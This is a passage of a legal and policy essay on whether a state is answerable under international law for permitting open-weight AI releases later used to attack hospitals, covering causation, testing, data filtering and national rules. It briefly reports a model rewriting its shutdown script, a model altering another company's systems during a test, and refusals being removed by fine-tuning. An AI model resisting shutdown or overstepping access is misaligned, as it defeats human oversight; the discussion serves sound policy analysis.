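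The sceptical reading contains two arguments against C that need separate answers. One is that the release adds little risk because criminals already have equivalent tools, which challenges C's third premise. The other is that the models are dangerous but nobody can keep them from criminals, which concerns the fourth premise, about reasonable means of prevention. Uren seems closer to the second argument, since by late July he expected that open-weight models would soon be capable of the kind of attack that hit Hugging Face.

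For the models of mid-2025, the evidence favors the view that a release added little risk. That view is less convincing for hacking with K3, which clearly outperformed the open-weight model that had led a month earlier. For biology, neither OpenAI's study nor the laboratory trial can support a confident answer about the models of late 2026, and A should not treat the lack of a newer study as evidence that the risk is low.

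### The replacement argument

Even if C proves that the model was more dangerous than anything else the group could have used that day, A can argue that refusing the release would have achieved almost nothing, because a developer in another state, G, would soon have published an equally dangerous model. On this argument, the group would have waited a few weeks and then attacked the same hospitals.

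The speed of recent releases makes this plausible. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June 2026, and K3 had overtaken it by the end of July. A could add that refusal might even make C worse off. If A's developer tests its models carefully and G's does not, the replacement could be more dangerous than the model A stopped.

However, A would have to show how soon somebody outside A would have published an open-weight model as capable as the one it refused. AISI's figure of four to seven months is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. The time until that release could be much shorter or longer.

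The replacement also has to come from outside A. Both open-weight models in AISI's comparison came from Chinese companies, as did K3. If A were China, a general rule on releases would cover all three developers, so the Chinese government could not claim that one developer's release would inevitably replace another's. A small state with a single start-up could argue much more convincingly that others would release anyway.

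A's refusal might also delay the replacement. Developers learn from each other's published models, and a company in G may publish partly to keep up with a rival in A. G's government may also be considering restrictions, as both the American and Chinese governments were in July 2026. If A and G each allowed releases because they expected the other to, both predictions would come true only because both governments had acted on them.

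### A worked example

A simple formula for the harm a release adds is the yearly harm from misuse, times the number of years by which the release brings the capability forward, times the share of misusers who have no substitute.

Suppose people who misuse the model do 600 million US dollars of damage a year worldwide, and each does about the same amount. Suppose also that one in five could not have done it with a closed model, an older open-weight model or ordinary hacking tools. If A's release comes six months before an equal model from G, the added harm is 600 million × 0.5 × 0.2, or 60 million dollars. If G's developer is only a month behind, the added harm falls to 10 million. These numbers are invented. The table also shows the results if the share without a substitute is lower or higher.

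| Lead over the next equal open model | 5% have no substitute | 20% have no substitute | 50% have no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $15 million | $60 million | $150 million |
| Three months | $7.5 million | $30 million | $75 million |
| One month | $2.5 million | $10 million | $25 million |

A release with only a short lead over the next one can still do substantial harm if many misusers have no substitute in the meantime. A one-month lead does more damage when half the misusers have no substitute than a six-month lead does when only one in twenty has none. The hacker in Addis Ababa would have a substitute, but a gang that needs a very cheap model, or a model that leaves no record with a provider, might not.

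The formula treats the yearly harm as fixed, but it could fall while the release is on hold. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. If hospitals spent an extra six months fixing their networks, the delay would prevent more harm than the table shows. If they did nothing, most of the harm would still happen, but later. The formula also leaves out the model's benefits, including those for defenders.

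Suppose that twelve developers in twelve states are preparing equal models, which will be ready one month apart, starting with A's. If only A refuses, the next developer publishes a month later and the world avoids 10 million dollars of harm, using the 20% column. If all twelve states refuse, and nobody else has an equal model until a month after the last of the twelve would be ready, the world avoids a year's worth of harm, or 120 million dollars. Once A's developer has published, the other eleven releases add nothing by this formula, so those eleven governments could truthfully say that their own developer's release made no difference. A could say that its developer's release made only a small difference.

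Small additions can also accumulate when each model is slightly more capable than the last. If every release raised the yearly harm by 5% over its predecessor, no release would look alarming compared with the one before, but after fifteen releases the yearly harm would have more than doubled, to about 1.25 billion dollars. Although their study supported OpenAI's release, Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small advances could reach a dangerous level, so they advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its added risk.

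### The Bosnian Genocide judgment

The best legal reply to the replacement argument is in the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case, *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces massacred the Muslim men of Srebrenica. The court found that Serbia had neither committed genocide nor been complicit in it, but held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide.

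Serbia's government had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs and must have known there was a serious risk of genocide. It claimed it had been powerless. The court replied that Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia could definitely have stopped the massacre. It was enough that Serbia had the means to try and had "manifestly refrained from using them".

In paragraph 430, the court rejected the defence that A would like to use. Under a duty of conduct, it is irrelevant whether a state claims, or even proves, that using all the means reasonably at its disposal would not have prevented the harm. The court noted that this is usually hard to prove, and that several states, each doing its duty, might together have achieved what one could not.

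That last point fits the twelve developers well. If every state could excuse itself because the next would have allowed the release, none would be in breach, even though together they could have delayed the harm by a year. Under the court's reasoning, A is responsible for what it failed to do, whatever G would have done.

When the court turned to reparation, however, it asked whether there was a sufficient degree of certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty (paragraph 462). It could not conclude that Serbia's efforts would have succeeded, so Bosnia received a formal declaration that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide, but no financial compensation for that breach.

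C could end up in the same position. A court might declare that A had been careless but award C nothing for the hospitals, because the group would probably have carried out the attack anyway with G's model. C would face this obstacle even if the court thought the group's choice to attack was entirely foreseeable.

C's chances of compensation would depend partly on when the attack took place. If the group attacked three weeks after the release and nobody published an equal model for six months, C could plausibly argue that a refusal would have prevented that attack. Messages in which the group complained that older models kept failing would strengthen this argument. If the attack came eight months after the release, when G's model had been available for two months, C would probably lose on this point.

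C might get some help from the rule that other causes of the same damage do not excuse a state. The court affirmed this rule in its 2025 climate opinion, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Suppose the group attacked with models from both A and G, and either model would have been enough. Read strictly, paragraph 462 would let both states avoid paying, because removing either model alone would not have stopped the attack. It would be odd if C recovered less because two states had been careless instead of one. Plakokefalos discusses this kind of difficulty, in which several causes contribute to one harm, in *Causation in the law of state responsibility and the problem of overdetermination*.

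But this rule does not clearly cover a model that the group could have used and did not. In that case, G's model is not a cause of the attack and is relevant only to what would have happened if A had refused. *Causation in the Law of State Responsibility*, an article in *The British Yearbook of International Law*, argues that courts should ask whether the injury was foreseeable, instead of requiring a "sufficiently direct and certain" link. That test would make it easier for C to connect the release with a criminal attack, but it would not by itself answer A's claim that the attack would have happened anyway.

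### From genocide to the no-harm rule

A would object that a judgment about genocide should not decide a dispute about software. The court said it was not setting a general rule for every duty to prevent. The duty under the Genocide Convention is also unusually demanding, because it binds any state that can help to restrain genocide "in any degree". A careful state may take the legitimate benefits of a release into account, but no government may weigh the prevention of genocide against the commercial benefits of letting it happen.

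Serbia also had influence over the people who carried out the killings, whereas A has none over the group in B. But A does have power over the developer, and C is complaining about how A used that power.

The United Nations court applied the 2007 test for a causal link to climate harm in 2025, so that requirement already extends beyond genocide. A would find it hard to rely on that half of the 2007 reasoning while dismissing the other half, the rejection of the futility defence, as specific to genocide. That rejection also follows from the nature of a duty of conduct, which includes due diligence under the no-harm rule. The point about combined efforts is, if anything, most useful when many states contribute to the harm.

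Still, a measure's usefulness must matter to some extent. Even in the genocide case, the court spoke of measures that "might have contributed" to prevention and of means "likely to have a deterrent effect". Under the no-harm rule, a state owes only reasonable measures, and whether a measure is reasonable depends partly on its benefits and drawbacks. If a permanent ban would keep a model from criminals for only two days, while depriving clinics of a useful tool, A could defend its refusal to impose one by arguing that the ban was not a reasonable measure, so A never owed it.

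The same defence would be much weaker if no one had run a short test before release. A test costs little, and it might have led the developer to change the model or warned C's hospitals. A could not excuse the lack of a test merely by predicting that G's developer would have published without one.

A is in a stronger position if an equal open-weight model was already available on the day of the release. A would then not need to predict what G would do or argue that prevention was futile. The group could have downloaded the other model instead, so C would have trouble showing that the release added any risk.

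## What a careful state would require before release

C's last two premises are that A had reasonable means of preventing the harm and did not use them. Export control law shows that a government can review material before publication, but not how thorough the review must be or what results should lead officials to refuse a release.

### The care expected of a good government

The fullest account of due diligence is the International Law Commission's commentary to article 3 of its Prevention Articles. Those articles probably do not cover the release of model weights, because they require physical consequences. But a court that found a duty elsewhere in international law would still have to decide what that duty requires, and would probably turn to this commentary.

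Under paragraph 4, a state must pass and apply laws that incorporate accepted international standards, which help to show whether its measures were suitable. Paragraph 6 requires it to enforce those laws, and paragraph 7 confirms that it owes its best efforts, not a guarantee. Later paragraphs require the state to make reasonable efforts to learn the relevant facts and act on them in time, to keep up with new technology, and to take more care where the hazard is greater. Overall, the state must take the care expected of "a good Government".

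When a private company carries out a risky activity, the state's job is to set up a regulatory framework and apply it, so A's officials would not have to test models themselves. Under Articles 6 to 8, the framework should require permission before the activity starts, an assessment that covers harm in other countries, and notice to the states likely to suffer it. The company normally does the assessment and pays for prevention as far as it is responsible for the operation. However, the International Law Commission presumes that the state will designate an authority to evaluate the company's assessment and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. A therefore could not simply blame the developer if A's regulator had approved a careless test.

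The commentary also cites Britain's definition of due diligence in the *Alabama* arbitration: "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The arbitrators seem to have preferred the American definition, under which diligence had to match the importance of the matter and the strength of the state concerned. A therefore could not fully answer C's complaint by showing that it protected its own hospitals just as badly. After the Sandoz company polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not shown due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. C wants a similar admission from A about its AI industry.

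Paragraph 21 would also help C, because it places the greater burden of proof on the state of origin when the parties dispute whether that state complied. C does not have the test reports or the officials' emails, which A holds.

### Whether there is a standard to fall short of

A could answer that nobody has set a standard for open-weight models, so it can't have fallen short of one. Özcan and colleagues support the first claim. In July 2025 they found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model. One company could judge a model too dangerous to release while another published a similar one after hardly any evaluation. Meta had just released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework.

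Some developers have since become more specific. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that hosting a model and publishing its weights now require separate approvals, so a model that is safe enough for DeepSeek's website will not automatically qualify for download. The company will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. The policy refers to "red lines" from a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also describes restrictions on opening weights.

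DeepSeek's policy weakens A's answer, even though it is not an international standard and the company can change it at any time. Under paragraph 13 of the commentary, a court asks what care people generally consider appropriate to the risk, and the International Law Commission expected this to change over time. OpenAI tested a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss before publishing it in 2025, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, now treats publication as a separate decision. A government could hardly claim in late 2026 that such precautions were unheard of.

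States must also identify risks that nobody has yet recognised, so A had to find out what the model could do, even if no treaty specified which score was too high. The lack of a standard is a fairly good defence if C complains that A chose the wrong threshold, but a poor one if A never assessed the model.

### Testing the weights and altered copies

Before an open release, testers should examine the weights without the provider's filters, because that is what the group in B will have. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that in late November 2026, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails, and in 12% with filters switched on. This test concerned a model resisting control, not hacking, but a government that had tested only the filtered version would have greatly underestimated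 the behaviour.

The testers should then train copies of the model to misbehave, as OpenAI did, because an attacker can do the same. They should probably also test the model after harmless fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

A basic test is clearly feasible, since the British and American institutes published their first assessment of K3 before its release. Fine-tuning a model of that size for a worst-case test would take longer and cost more, but the state could reasonably make the developer pay. State A would struggle to argue that it could not have required even the basic test.

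Tests are better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. If a model breaks into a simulated network, officials know that it can. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor tools or stopped too early, and someone more patient may later succeed. A careful state would therefore treat a clean result as one piece of evidence that the model is safe, and would ask how hard the testers had tried.

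### Filtering the training data

A developer can also leave hazardous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text on biology topics that could help with weapons, and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. They then trained those models on the missing subject to see whether they would pick up the knowledge.

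Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had generally failed within a few dozen steps of such hostile training. The filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (small units of text) about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so filtering protects best against people who do not know what to look up.

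This is the most encouraging result on durability, but it does little to protect C's hospitals. K3 is about 400 times larger than the filtered models, and what worked on a small model may not work on a large one. Hacking is also harder to filter out than virology, since an attacker needs much of the same knowledge as an ordinary programmer. And a developer has to filter the data before training begins, so officials who read an alarming report a week before the release could not require it. A would need rules that apply months earlier.

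If the model had helped somebody make a biological weapon, C could argue more strongly that A should have required filtering, because the possible harm is much greater and the evidence concerns biology. Even then, one study of small models might not be enough to justify requiring a particular technique. C would have a better argument that A should have required the developer to explain how it had dealt with hazardous data.

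### How long other safeguards last

Users of an open-weight model can remove or bypass most other safeguards. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) argues that request limits, access controls, watermarks that identify a model's output, and monitoring all become largely irrelevant once people can run the model themselves. A downloaded model still has its built-in refusals, but fine-tuning can remove them, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss confirmed. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) accepts that removal sometimes takes only minutes.

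MacCarthy nevertheless thinks developers should have to include safeguards, because people can also strip them from closed models, for instance through distillation. The comparison slightly understates the advantage of closed models, whose developers can notice and block an account that does this. But the conclusion is reasonable, because a refusal will stop somebody who acts on impulse and doesn't know how to alter a model, and it barely inconveniences honest users.

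Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would not stop the group in B, which fine-tuned its copy. If C's only complaint were that A allowed weak safeguards, A would say that stronger ones would have been removed just as quickly. That argument would not excuse a breach, but C could lose its compensation because of it. The argument also works against A, because a regulator who approved the model for refusing dangerous requests on release day would have relied on a safeguard that specialists knew would not last.

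### Staged access, warnings and refusal

Staged release can also apply to the weights themselves. A US government report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), describes giving weights to vetted researchers first, or releasing parts of a model gradually so that problems can emerge at each stage. The research that makes a stage useful usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. C would benefit most if hospital security teams and software companies could use the model before the public, to find and repair flaws. But every recipient of the weights can leak them. De Gregorio also suggests publishing most of a model and keeping its most sensitive parts behind controls, but calls this technically challenging.

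A could warn other governments whatever it decided about the release. Article 8 of the Prevention Articles would have A send its risk assessment to the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their response before authorising the release. The International Law Commission expected the notice to include the state's own analysis as well as raw data.

This procedure suits a dam near a border. But almost every country has hospitals with computers, so A would have to notify nearly every country, and the six-month waiting period is about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. A court would be unlikely to apply the waiting period to a model release, but it could still hold that a warning must arrive in time for somebody to use it. A should send details of the flaws that the model finds most easily to security agencies privately, since a public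 list would also help attackers.

The public warning about K3 came from Britain and the United States, not from China, where the developer works. If C brought a claim over K3, China could say that C already knew of the risk. C would be right to reply that the duty to warn belongs to the state of origin, but it would have to explain what a second warning would have added. Perhaps China had information about the model's training that foreign testers lacked.

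The last measure is to refuse permission. Under article 6, an activity needs the state's permission before it starts and should not go ahead if the state denies it. Officials then need a threshold for deciding when to refuse. De Gregorio would restrict specific abilities, such as consistently writing working attacks on critical flaws, instead of whole models. He is wary of thresholds based on the computing power used in training, because they can catch a harmless model that was trained inefficiently and miss a dangerous one that was trained efficiently. DeepSeek's comparison with existing models could miss a danger that grows in small steps.

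Any threshold would be awkward to apply, as K3 shows, because regulators have no accepted standard for deciding whether one success in ten simulated attacks is too many.

Critics say a ban would be pointless because criminals would download the model elsewhere. MacCarthy replies that people who want a large model generally need a hosting platform or a cloud company, both of which the law can reach. The critics have a point about a model that is already public, but A is in an easier position because only its own developer has the file before release. A court would still be slower to demand refusal than any other measure, because the benefits of release would be lost and free expression is protected.

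### European, American and Chinese rules in late 2026

A court would also look at what other governments require, partly because their practice helps to show what is reasonable.

| | Main rules on open weights | Dangerous-capability test before an open release | Main stated concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, with an exemption for free and open-source models that does not extend to models with systemic risk | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Health, safety and rights in the EU, and its market |
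| United States | A voluntary review that leaves out open-weight models | No | National security and competition with China |
| China | Rules on generative AI services since 2023, for open and closed models | No public requirement found, though authorities are building a safety benchmark | Development and security together |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to what C wants. It exempts free and open-source models from most of its obligations unless they pose systemic risk, which depends on a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models against theft. De Gregorio points out that "free and open-source" is ambiguous. If it requires publishing the training data as well as the weights, most open-weight models do not qualify, but if the weights are enough, some risky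 models could escape scrutiny. This ambiguity matters mainly for models not classed as posing systemic risk, because the others lose the exemption anyway. Moonshot's licence might not qualify under either definition because of its commercial restrictions.

The Act also applies to foreign developers who make a model available in the EU, for example on Hugging Face. In a voluntary code of practice finished in July 2025, the EU accepts that developers can't monitor published models. It asks them to concentrate on safeguards before release and on telling users about the risks, as Özcan and colleagues explain. If the developer in A worked in Paris, A could therefore point to a fairly complete legal framework, and the dispute would be about enforcement.

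American policy began with monitoring. After receiving 332 public comments, the Commerce Department's NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, set thresholds, compare models with them and be ready to restrict access. This was sensible advice for a careful state facing uncertainty, whether or not anyone had international law in mind. But NTIA admitted a serious problem with this approach, which is that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after the model was released.

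The government did not apply that approach consistently. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on catastrophic risks from AI, and in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the framework does not cover open-weight models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models might be reviewed later if their abilities jumped. By 10 September the government had still not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so other states can't adopt it as a standard.

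MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to an industry campaign, led by Nvidia and a new association of small companies, against controls on Chinese open models. He thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban but wrong to oppose testing. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached another company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor. Reviewing the closed model while exempting the open one makes little sense, because Meta can withdraw only the closed one.

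Some Americans who want more open models also accept evaluations before release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes exempting laboratories from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. If both supporters and critics of open weights propose evaluations, it is harder for a government that requires none to call them unreasonable.

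The American debate over Chinese models has mostly been about dependence on China and Chinese companies copying American models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November, officials worried about both and were considering whether to make US companies disclose that they use Chinese AI, but had stopped short of restrictions.

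China supports both open release and control of risk. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source, then called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading only half of the speech. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected behaviour.

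*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in July. Policy analysts quoted in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) said that tighter regulation might be close. The commerce ministry's October draft on export controls does not settle whether it is.

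Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, and so cannot have thought the risk unacceptable. That is probably true in a loose sense. But a government may also fail to stop a release because nobody examined it closely, and from outside this looks the same as a decision that the risk was acceptable. Under due diligence the two cases are very different, because only in the second did the government judge the risk.

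### Whether any state acts out of duty to others

None of these governments has justified its rules on open weights by citing a duty under international law to protect people in other countries. The EU defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU's own market. American officials talk about security and competition. According to Webster, a cyber threat to Chinese interests is the danger most likely to change minds in Beijing. Xi did speak of "common benefit", but as a reason to share models.

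International declarations are no more helpful to C. The February 2025 Paris AI summit declaration had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign. It endorsed open-source AI for the public, and Özcan and colleagues note that it did not deal separately with the most advanced models.

This silence does not disprove the duty, though A would say it does. A new rule of customary law specifically about model weights would need *opinio juris*, and there is almost no sign of that. But C does not need such a rule if the general duty already covers weights. No state had accepted a custom about smelters in particular before the Trail Smelter tribunal ruled against Canada. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice also refused to infer a custom from the mere fact that states had refrained from prosecuting, because they had to have refrained out of a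 sense of legal obligation. By the same reasoning, a government does not deny a duty by saying nothing about it.

Governments also have a reason to keep quiet. If the United States accused China of breaching the no-harm rule by allowing K3's release, it would have to accept the same duty for the open models of Meta and Nvidia. Because silence protects governments' own companies, it is weak evidence of what they think the law is.

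The silence matters more to how much care A owes. If most governments with capable developers require no test before an open release, A can say that it did what others do. C would answer that two or three governments can't lower the standard for everyone by all neglecting it. The *Alabama* arbitrators' dislike of a purely national standard supports C, although Britain had accepted specific rules in that dispute and A has not. A cautious court would probably ask A only for things that several careful governments or developers already do, which would include testing the weights before release but not banning the release of models above a fixed score.

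### No test at all

Suppose A has no law on releases, its officials never ask about the model, and the developer publishes it untested. C has a good case that A breached its duty, because A made no effort to inform itself. A can't plead that its own law gave officials no power to act, since the *Alabama* arbitrators rejected that excuse.

State A is judged by what a properly informed observer would have seen, not by what its officials knew, so A could not excuse itself simply by saying that nobody knew the model was dangerous.

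Unlike most victims of a factory accident, C can have experts carry out the missing test years later, because an exact copy of the model is still available. The experts would have to use only methods that existed on the day of the release, since better tools may have made the same weights more dangerous. If the model breaks into a network like a small clinic's, C has shown what A would have learned from testing the model before release.

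If the reconstructed test finds nothing alarming, a court might still declare that A was careless, but C would probably receive no compensation, because a careful government would have allowed the same release.

### A test that found nothing

Now suppose that A's law requires an independent test of the weights and fine-tuned copies. The testers report that the model adds little to existing tools, and A approves the release. Eight months later, the group in B finds a new way to train the model for attacks on hospital networks.

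C would probably lose, because the International Law Commission states explicitly that the state of origin does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, and A did roughly what a good government would do. But if A learned of the new method before the attack, it had to pass on a warning.

C could then argue only that the test was poor, or that the report was thorough but no official read it. The testers might have used the hosted version with its filters on, never tried fine-tuning, or compared the model with competitors that were a year out of date. Since A carries the greater burden of proof, a single page stating that the model had passed would be weak evidence. A would need to show who did the testing, what they tried and why they stopped.

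Real reports are unlikely to be so clear. The assessment of K3 found a real ability to attack, but with clear limits. A careful regulator could allow that release or delay it for a month, and a court should hesitate to call either choice a breach. The court could more easily find a breach if the regulator gave no reasons or ignored what the report implied about clinics abroad.

### A release despite a known danger

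In the version that is worst for A, the test shows that the model can usually break into a small clinic's network without help. Officials read the report and let the developer publish the model unchanged.

State A could have foreseen the harm and had at least one obvious way to reduce it. Knowledge of a danger does not by itself prove a breach, because the Prevention Articles give affected states a right to have their interests considered but no veto. State A would want a record showing that its officials had considered hospitals in other countries, warned those countries' governments, and considered delaying release or giving defenders the model first. If an equally capable open model was already available, and the officials explained that refusing release would have achieved little, a court might accept their decision.

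Without such a record, it is hard to see how A could defend itself. It would be harder still if officials had kept the report secret to protect the developer's launch, because A would then have failed even the narrowest version of the Corfu Channel duty, which is to warn. C would still have to show that this failure contributed to the damage. If C's hospitals had ignored every earlier warning, A could argue that another would have made no difference.

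A government that tests a model creates evidence that can be used against it. If courts counted only what officials actually knew, a government could best avoid liability by closing its testing institute. The duty to identify risks removes much of this incentive, because a state is also answerable for what it should have known. Some incentive remains, because a report in the government's files makes its knowledge easier to prove.

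### States with little capacity to test

Many states could not carry out any of these tests. The International Law Commission expects less of a state with a weaker economy and fewer trained people, but such a state must still exercise a minimum of vigilance.

That minimum need not cost much. A small state could require developers to announce a release some weeks ahead and to pay for an outside test. A university or a foreign institute might evaluate the result instead of a government body. Under article 4, states should seek help from a competent international organisation where necessary, although no organisation has to provide it. Even a state that had never tested a model could read what others publish, such as the British and American report on K3.

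The kind of state also matters. A country that hosts a company rich enough to train a leading model usually has some capacity to supervise that company. A judge would be sceptical if such a country claimed it lacked the resources to do so, especially if it had attracted the developer by promising not to regulate it.

The plea is much more convincing from F, where a hobbyist removes the safeguards from somebody else's model and publishes the copy. That takes one person and some rented computing time, and could happen in any country without the government knowing. Nobody could reasonably expect F to test every altered model that its residents upload. But if C or a hosting platform told F which file was dangerous and who had published it, F would not need a laboratory to ask that person to take it down.
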